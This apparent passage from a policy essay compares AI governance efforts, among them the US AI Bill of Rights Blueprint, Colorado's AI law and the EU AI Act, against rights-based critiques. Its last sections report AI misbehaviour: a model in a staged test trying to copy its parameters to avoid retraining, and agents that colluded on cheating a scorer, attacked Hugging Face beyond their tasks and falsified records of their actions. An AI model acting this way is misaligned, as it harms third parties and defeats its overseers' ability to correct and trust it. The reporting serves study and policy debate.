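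Improvements in accuracy also don't always last. In *Two-Face* (2021), Microsoft's product was the most accurate of those tested, yet its lowest scores were always for Black women. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports that, among masculine-looking people aged 18 to 45, there were 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people. Better accuracy can't solve every problem either. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites an audit in which commercial products did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people because they had no label for that group.

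"Gender Shades" tested whether programs could tell women's faces from men's. It is sometimes cited as proof that police face recognition is biased, but matching a face to a mugshot is a different task. Better evidence on matching came in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 algorithms. Many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In American police photographs, the highest rate of false matches was for American Indians.

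### What the record shows about influence

None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites "Gender Shades", the study that made reporting results by subgroup famous. For face recognition, the notes rely on press reports of wrongful arrests. They also cite a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others on "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The idea of subgroup reporting can therefore be traced into the Blueprint through that paper.

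Other influences are easier to establish. The White House OSTP cites Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* on the sexualised results of searches such as "Black girls", and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* for evidence that automated systems can amplify inequality. It also cites reports by AI Now and Data & Society on the design of impact assessments. The healthcare study's influence is the clearest, because the notes cite it twice and its lead author, Ziad Obermeyer, spoke on one of OSTP's six panels. But he is a physician who studies bias in medicine and does not belong to the feminist or Indigenous movements described here.

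According to the consultation record, Gebru sat on the panel about AI and democratic values. Buolamwini, Palantir and the face-recognition company Clearview AI were among 130 organisations and individuals who answered a request for information on biometric technology. OSTP also met with Google, Meta and Microsoft. The panel summaries attribute views to "various panelists", so readers can't trace any particular sentence to Gebru.

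The strongest evidence is who wrote the document. In October 2021, Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had written about the Black Panthers' campaign against medical discrimination, and Eric Lander, then head of OSTP, called for an AI bill of rights. Nelson led the office for most of 2022. Rashida Richardson, a senior adviser there, had directed policy research at AI Now. Her colleague Sorelle Friedler had co-edited the conference volume in which Buolamwini and Gebru published "Gender Shades". In the launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote that algorithms in many sectors were "plagued by bias and discrimination". These officials knew the research whether or not the document cited it. Their careers show that people from the field of algorithmic fairness wrote federal policy, but not that any one paper changed it.

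The Blueprint resembles work on Indigenous data sovereignty but has no other link to it. Under the Blueprint, organisations should assess and redress harm to communities as well as individuals, and its definition of communities includes Tribes, Bands and Villages. Considering harm to communities would help in cases like the Khoisan genomes, where individual consent left the group without a say. But the definition groups tribes with neighbourhoods and social networks, while under data sovereignty a tribe is a people with authority to govern. No endnote cites the CARE principles. The artist Amelia Winger-Bearskin, of the Seneca-Cayuga Nation, responded to the request on biometrics, but the published lists of respondents, panellists and meetings include no tribal government.

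### From white paper to binding rules

OSTP has no power to regulate, so others had to put the principles into effect. In July 2023, Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) urged the administration to implement the Blueprint across the federal government. Buolamwini and other AI experts had met President Biden in San Francisco the month before.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order names the Blueprint as a source of those practices, which include public consultation, notice, checks for discrimination and human review.

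The same order required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, and to report the results of their safety tests. It contained rules against both discrimination and the misuse of very powerful models, which weakens the claim that a government must choose between the two. However, the order did not have to divide a budget between them, and Congress passed neither set of rules.

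The budget office issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024 and a companion memo on buying AI that autumn. M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum practices or stop using a system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. No earlier rule advancing the harm-centred agenda had as much force over the American government. M-24-10 excluded national security systems but covered much of federal law enforcement, including face recognition, which narrowed one of the Blueprint's widest exceptions.

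Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline. Three days later he ordered the budget office to revise both memos, and it issued replacements in April. Despite the revocation, M-25-21, the new memo on use, still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects (including those on civil rights), monitor it, train its operators and offer people an appeal. It dropped the separate duty to find and reduce discrimination, the duty to notify people whom a system had harmed, and the right to opt out. Someone with no interest in racial justice could defend all the remaining requirements as sound management.

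### Colorado's law, rewritten before it began

The Colorado AI Act, passed in May 2024, was the most ambitious state law of this kind. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*, businesses would have had to assess these systems' effects, tell consumers about them and disclose how they guarded against algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which is close enough to the Blueprint's "unjustified different treatment or impacts" to suggest borrowing, but not to prove it.

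Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on changes. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing among other things that the act would force it to make its Grok model express the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes pushes companies into making decisions by race and sex, which the Constitution forbids. Three days later, a judge suspended enforcement with the state's agreement. The legislature then passed a replacement by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled on either argument.

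Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, Colorado's replacement law requires a business to give notice before it uses a covered system to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can then correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained human with the authority to overrule the system. Given these rights, Tech Times is too harsh in calling the law "notice-only", though the duty of care against discrimination and the annual impact assessments are gone.

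Suppose a screening program in Denver rejects a Black tenant because of an eviction that never happened. The new law lets her find the false record and have it corrected. Now suppose her record is accurate, but the program gives so much weight to old evictions that it rejects Black applicants far more often than white applicants who would pay the rent just as reliably. She can't correct the score, and her own file won't reveal the pattern. Finding it requires comparing results across groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and the new law no longer requires anyone to do that. She could still sue under older housing law, but she would have to find the evidence herself.

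Enforcement is also weak. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, businesses may get 60 days to fix a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. In late October 2026, the attorney general was still taking comments on draft rules, and a court order kept him from enforcing the law. Business groups wanted changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

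Other states have chosen narrower rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Connecticut employers have had to say in official mass-layoff notices since 1 October whether AI was involved.

### Why the gains were easy to reverse

| Safeguard | Federal memo, 2024 | Federal memo, 2025 | Colorado act of 2024 (never in force) | Colorado law of 2026 |
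|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | No |
| Specific duty to prevent discrimination | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Opt-out | Yes, where practicable | No | No | No |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | Users and the public, where appropriate | No | No |

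Human review is the only safeguard that appears in all four columns, and each text places conditions on it. Both federal and state rules lost the duty to prevent discrimination, which the harm-centred researchers had done most to justify.

Legal form explains most of this at the federal level, since a president can revoke an executive order and the budget office can replace its own memos. Nelson and her colleagues could fairly answer that Congress was not about to pass a civil-rights law for algorithms, and that an order was better than nothing. The order gave agencies a shared list of practices, several of which remained in place after it was revoked.

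Colorado did have a statute, but the statute still lost its central duty. The long delay mattered because companies covered by the act had two years to organise against it before any tenant or job applicant had used it. People in Illinois, by contrast, have used the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the Blueprint's examples. It requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets people sue if they don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. After years of business lobbying, legislators limited the damages in 2024 but kept the right to sue.

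## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes legally binding much of what the US Blueprint could only recommend. It applies in 27 countries, and companies that break it face fines. The Act covers both discriminatory hiring software and, through its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, AI systems that might escape human control.

### What the Act regulates

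The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It places no special duties on most of them, such as spam filters. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The Act allows high-risk systems if they meet certain requirements. These systems include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for listed uses in eight areas, among them hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has lighter duties.

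Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not most private employers. A city council that wanted a program to flag suspicious benefit claims would have to write down how it would use the program, which groups it might harm, who would oversee it and what would happen if something went wrong. The Dutch tax authority once used such a program, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and wrongly accused thousands of families.

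Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Developers of models in this category must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not limit training itself, as the pause requested in the 2023 letter would have.

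### What the coalitions asked for

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital-rights groups, coordinated much of the campaign over the Act. In 2020 it and its partners launched Reclaim Your Face, which sought to end the use of faces and other bodily traits to monitor everyone in a public place. Reclaim Your Face's official petition fell far short of the million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond. But in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public, with no exception for the police.

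The coalition set out its wider programme in November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the Act. In *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, Amnesty International and 113 other organisations called the proposed risk categories "dysfunctional", because a system's danger depends partly on where it is used. They wanted an easy way to add to the list of banned practices, a duty on deployers to assess and register their systems, and enforceable rights for individuals.

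A year later, a joint statement focused on migrants and other marginalised communities, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *163 civil society organisation call on EU* (2022). Amnesty International and about 150 other groups repeated the main demands in *EU Trilogues* (2023), as the Parliament, the Commission and the member states began their final negotiations. They also asked for clear duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, so that the burden would not fall on small firms using those systems. AI Now and DAIR had asked for much the same that April.

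### What became of the demands

In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), Amnesty International and its partners compared the final text with their demands. The table draws mainly on their analysis.

| Demand | Outcome | What the 2024 Act does, with the main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Adopted | Documentation for most; testing and risk reduction for the most capable |
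| Ban on social scoring by companies as well as governments | Adopted, with conditions | Covers both, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Accessibility for disabled people | Partly adopted | Required of high-risk systems only |
| Rights impact assessment by every deployer of a high-risk system | Weakened | Covers some deployers; no duty to consult those affected; police and migration authorities need not publish a summary |
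| Public register of high-risk systems in use | Weakened | Public bodies must register; private deployers need not; police and migration entries are secret |
| Complaints, explanations and remedies | Weakened | Rights to complain and to an explanation, but no full chapter on the rights of affected people |
| Full ban on face recognition in public | Weakened | Police may use it live to find missing people, prevent attacks or trace suspects in serious crimes; searches of recorded footage remain legal |
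| Full ban on predictive policing | Weakened | Bans predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality; forecasts about places remain legal |
| Full ban on emotion recognition | Weakened | Banned at work and in schools; police and migration authorities may use it |
| Disclosure of environmental costs | Weakened | Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use, but not water or minerals |
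| Bans on profiling migrants and forecasting migration to stop it | Refused | Some migration tools are high-risk; forecasting tools are not on the list |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Refused | The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, whoever builds them |
| No discretion for companies over what counts as high-risk | Refused | A provider may decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk |
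| The same rules for exported systems | Refused | Companies may export systems that are banned in the EU |

Most of the weakened demands lost their force in policing and border control. Employers may not use software to read their workers' emotions, but border agencies may use it on people applying for asylum, and the public can't look up which systems those agencies use. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, said in its *The EU AI Act* that the prohibitions were "so full of loopholes" that some of the most dangerous uses remained legal.

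The coalition also objected that the Act would legalise some live face recognition for the first time. This is partly unfair, because police can use the exceptions only in countries whose parliaments pass a law allowing it. The coalition's objection to the national-security exemption is harder to answer. A government that calls a surveillance system a security matter avoids both the ban and the impact assessment, and the coalition found no clear procedure for checking the government's claim.

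Two of the Act's bans leave out gender, which matters particularly to feminists. The Commission's proposal banned systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability. The coalition wanted to add gender, race, migration status and several other characteristics, but legislators added only a person's "social or economic situation". They also banned programs that use bodily data to infer race, religion or sexual orientation, but not those that infer gender. The products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested in 2018, which inferred gender from faces, would therefore still be legal, though they might count as high-risk.

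### Can risk categories capture discrimination?

Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, compared the Act with other international texts on AI and found that it pays significant attention to gender. Her evidence doesn't fully support this finding. Recital 27, which mentions gender equality, is in the preamble and creates no legal duty by itself. Article 95, which she reads as asking developers to prevent harm to gender equality, concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

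Cupać's criticism of the method is more persuasive. She argues that risk-based rules focus on separate, usually measurable injuries, and so miss patterns that emerge only from many small ones. Suppose thirty employers buy different hiring programs, each of which ranks mothers slightly lower than other applicants. Each provider could judge its own program's effect tolerable, but a mother who applied to all thirty employers would be at a serious disadvantage. Cupać also finds that most of the texts she examined ignore intersectionality, and she wants researchers to develop alternatives based on rights and participation.

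Before a regulator can measure a risk, somebody must decide whose injuries count and how much injury is acceptable. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that these decisions repeat existing ideas about whose interests matter. The Act's treatment of migrants is a good example. Fry also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate how likely or how bad an outcome is. Under uncertainty, putting a technology into a risk category can make a guess look like a measurement, and estimates of the risk of extinction by AI have the same weakness.

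Defenders of risk categories can answer that regulators have limited staff and must set priorities, as they would under a rights-based law. European equality and data-protection law also still apply to systems that the Act does not regulate. This answers the general complaint fairly well, but it doesn't explain why emotion recognition should be an unacceptable risk in an office and a tolerable one in an asylum interview.

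The 2021 coalition's more practical worry about borrowing from product-safety law was that companies would show compliance by following technical standards written by industry-dominated private bodies. Technicians would then decide, for example, how much racial disparity a hiring program may show. The standards later caused a separate problem because they were not ready in time.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

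Article 55 describes its duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to explain how companies could meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, xAI signed only the one on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

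Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists threats to fundamental rights, along with loss of control and cyberattacks, among the large-scale dangers that developers must address. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights when that harm can spread widely.

In practice, the Code does not treat the two kinds of danger equally. Its first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final version left it off the compulsory list. Developers must now look for further systemic risks, including risks to rights, and decide which ones their models pose. The definition of systemic risk also covers only risks specific to very capable models. Because small models discriminate too, a company could argue that bias in its largest model is an ordinary risk that belongs under the rules for hiring or credit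 systems. It could not use this argument to avoid studying loss of control. Silva and Oduro found the same division in the companies' own safety frameworks, and it now appears in guidance that the Commission has approved.

The penalties, however, favour the rights agenda. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the limits for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3%.

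### The Omnibus and the new timetable

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, and the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to its preamble, the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that check compliance were delayed.

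| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans under Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing, with the rights impact assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
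| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can enforce the rules on systemic risk 16 months before an employer's hiring software has to meet the high-risk requirements. OpenAI must already report serious incidents involving its largest models. A woman rejected by a hiring program in January 2027 can sue under equality law, but the developer will not yet have to show that it checked the training data for bias. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists 2 August 2030 among the last deadlines, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Large EU migration databases also have until 2030.

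The EU's bans on social scoring and other abuses took effect before any duty on general-purpose models, so it would be wrong to conclude that the EU put catastrophe first. The high-risk rules also require far more administration, with standards for many products and authorities in 27 countries, while the Commission itself supervises a few large developers of general-purpose models. Even so, the people whom rights groups wanted to protect have to wait for the high-risk rules. The Commission's smaller task may still be too much for its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

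The delay could have come with deeper cuts. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, says in *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* that the rights impact assessment, the reporting of energy use and the rules for AI models all survived the negotiations. The Omnibus also makes some audits easier. Testing a program for racial bias often requires data on race, which European privacy law protects strictly. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias testing. Deployers and the makers of other systems may now do so too, where strictly necessary.

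### The ban on "nudification"

The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The coalition had not requested this ban in 2021 or 2023, and the Commission had not proposed it. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, at first thought existing law was largely sufficient. Public anger grew after the Grok chatbot produced such images on X, and members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban. One of them, Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

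The ban covers tools designed for this purpose and general tools that foreseeably produce such images because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. A company that sells an image generator must therefore try to stop people from using it to undress a colleague in a photograph. Tools intended for intimate images must have a way to collect the consent of the person shown. The preamble defines consent as freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which comes close to the definition Klein and D'Ignazio suggested for data feminism.

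The ban does not cover every kind of picture involved in the scandal that led to it. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, Grok's output included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a bikini picture would probably remain legal under the Act. In Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, the researcher Silvia Semenzin points out that cultures define intimacy differently. A picture that removed a Muslim woman's headscarf could humiliate her without showing any of the listed body parts.

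When enforcement began on 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, UA.News reports. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, and said that individuals and organisations could complain to regulators or go to court. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the coalition had warned in 2021 that the Commission expected some countries to need only one person to supervise the entire Act.

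### Who can claim credit

The impact assessment is the campaigners' clearest gain. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it, the coalition asked for it that November, and the final Act contains it. Amnesty International and its partners claim to have "successfully convinced" the EU institutions on this point, and the sequence of events supports their claim, though members of parliament and academics also wanted the assessment. Credit for the rules on general-purpose models is even harder to divide, because the Future of Life Institute also campaigned for them and the arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations made them difficult to avoid.

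Anti-racist groups helped lead the coalition and signed its statements. Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice led the coalition's work, according to its 2024 analysis, and the European Network Against Racism signed both the 2021 and 2023 statements. Feminist signatories included Digitalfems and the Diotima Centre for Gender Rights & Equality. But none of the 13 organisations that drafted the 2023 statement works mainly on feminism or anti-racism, and the demands closest to those movements, such as protecting migrants from profiling, were the least successful. ECNL, a centre that supports non-profit organisations, says in *Packed with loopholes* that companies, police and security services had much more influence on the law than rights groups did.

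The imagery ban owes more to feminist ideas than to any feminist organisation identifiable from the public record. Its preamble calls the images "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women", and Virkkunen now describes them as gender-based violence. Feminists spent decades persuading governments to treat sexual humiliation as violence rather than bad taste, so the politicians who got the ban passed could rely on that argument without making it again.

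The Act does not provide for Indigenous data governance, although the Sámi, an Indigenous people, live in two member states, Sweden and Finland. It does not mention the CARE principles or give a people authority over data about its language or land. A deployer could name a Sámi community in an impact assessment as a group that a system might harm, but would not have to consult it. The published summaries of training data might help a little, but the Commission's template asks large developers to list only the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small Sámi or Māori broadcaster would probably not make the list, so it would still not know whether a company had used its recordings.

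## How far the agendas deal with highly capable future systems

The EU AI Act contains duties written for AI models that people might lose control of. Most of the other proposals contain nothing similar, some because their writers reject the subject and others because they address different problems. A broadcaster building a Māori speech recogniser has no reason to plan for superintelligence, but critics who tell legislators to set that danger aside should be able to defend their advice.

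### The nine cases compared

Highly capable future systems are AI systems that would match or exceed people across most tasks and could act with little supervision. In the table, "deliberate exclusion" means that the authors explicitly set such systems aside. "Indirect coverage" means that a rule or practice meant for something else could also apply to them.

| Treatment | Case | Would it bind developers? | A danger it would miss |
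|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exclusion | Reply to the pause letter | No, unless a legislature adopted its demands | Loss of control at a company that discloses its data |
| Deliberate exclusion | DAIR | No | Deception that workers and users can't detect |
| Deliberate exclusion | Data feminism | No | Harm to people nobody can yet identify and consult |
| Indirect coverage | Refusal | Only if a law or contract backs it | A system built by people who don't refuse |
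| Indirect coverage | Feminist AI Research Network | No | Failures other than bias and abuse |
| Indirect coverage | Te Hiku Media's licences | Only developers who sign | Anything a model can do without Māori data |
| Indirect coverage | US Blueprint | No, though a later order required reports until January 2025 | Accidents inside a laboratory |
| Treatment in its own terms | Indigenous protocols and Abundant Intelligences | No | An agent that deceives the people who train it |
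| Treatment in its own terms | EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | Systems used only for national security |

Some of these placements are debatable. Klein and D'Ignazio deliberately exclude "future hypothetical harm", but they discuss it in only a few sentences. The Abundant Intelligences researchers expect AI agents to gain autonomy and ask how people should live with them as possible kin, but they propose no safeguard against an agent that turns out to be hostile.

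In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare DAIR's research philosophy with a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants as little regulation as possible. They find that DAIR neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it, and that only DAIR treats not building a system as a respectable choice. They also accuse all three of determinism, because each describes a future that only its own remedy could change. This is unfair to DAIR, which predicts that AI will entrench inequality unless people resist, and spends its money on helping them do so.

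### Is the evidence too weak?

The most common reason for leaving out extinction is a lack of good evidence for it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch isn't a feminist organisation, but it shares many of the critics' concerns. They point out that we can measure how often a coin lands heads by tossing it repeatedly, whereas a forecast of AGI only records what experts believe. Longtermists treat both as the same kind of number when they calculate expected value.

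This is a good objection to the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because someone who can't calculate a probability can't call it negligible either. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The title sums up the opposing rule, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people should need before considering it. A city, for example, inspects a dam without knowing the odds that it will burst. The rule justifies looking into a danger but not putting it ahead of everything else. Loi and colleagues themselves say that long-term risks deserve attention.

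Loi and colleagues also suggest a route to catastrophe that longtermists neglect: violations of human rights could weaken democracy, making it harder for countries to cooperate on existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a misaligned AI and admit that it needs more research, but by their own standard it is equally speculative.

There can be no statistical record of human extinction, but researchers can look for some of the steps that might lead to it, such as AI systems getting around restrictions, hiding what they have done or working together against their developers' wishes. There is much more evidence on whether systems do these things than there was in 2023.

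### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The argument from scarce attention includes the testable claim that people who hear about extinction then care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

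In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Across the studies, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

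On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise could be due to chance. In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

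In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction hypothesis. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

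*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study's experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in taking the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Buolamwini's charge was about resources and legislators, and being lobbied for a year is very different from reading five headlines, as the study's participants did.

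Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about catastrophe had money and access. Showing that they pushed other subjects aside would require knowing what the same senators or donors would otherwise have done. Both safety and ethics papers increased in Silva and Oduro's count, and President Biden's order contained rules against both kinds of danger, so concern about catastrophe doesn't inevitably displace other subjects.

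Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about the harms the critics study.

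### The claim that capabilities are hype

Critics can more easily set highly capable systems aside if they see them mainly as a sales pitch. In June 2024, on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender (2024) discussed Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini model for dangerous capabilities. The company had found no strong ones, but she objected to the whole exercise as "the same nonsense we critique regularly". A year later, in *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) treated *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AGI by that year, as science fiction. They held the same position in May 2026, when *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat.

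Events have weakened the case for dismissing capability tests, although companies do exaggerate and nobody has shown that the *AI 2027* forecast is right. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recalls that in 2025 Anthropic reported a staged test in which its model Claude Opus 4, led to believe that a hostile group would retrain it, tried to copy its parameters to safety. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked a real company.

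### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, intending to keep them isolated from one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. On 8 July, some of these agents were looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

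Some agents assigned work to others, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked.

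Critics who say that safety researchers depend too much on the industry could cite several weaknesses in METR's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from cases marked in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR admits that it considered how its wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

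The weaknesses don't make the attack the publicity stunt that some people online suggested it was. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until Hugging Face published its post.

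### Who was responsible

The critics' third reason for avoiding talk of powerful machines is that it excuses the people who build them. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that the company neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the break-in, and that it suits OpenAI to credit its models with an autonomy they don't have. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, likewise objects that the phrase "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model.

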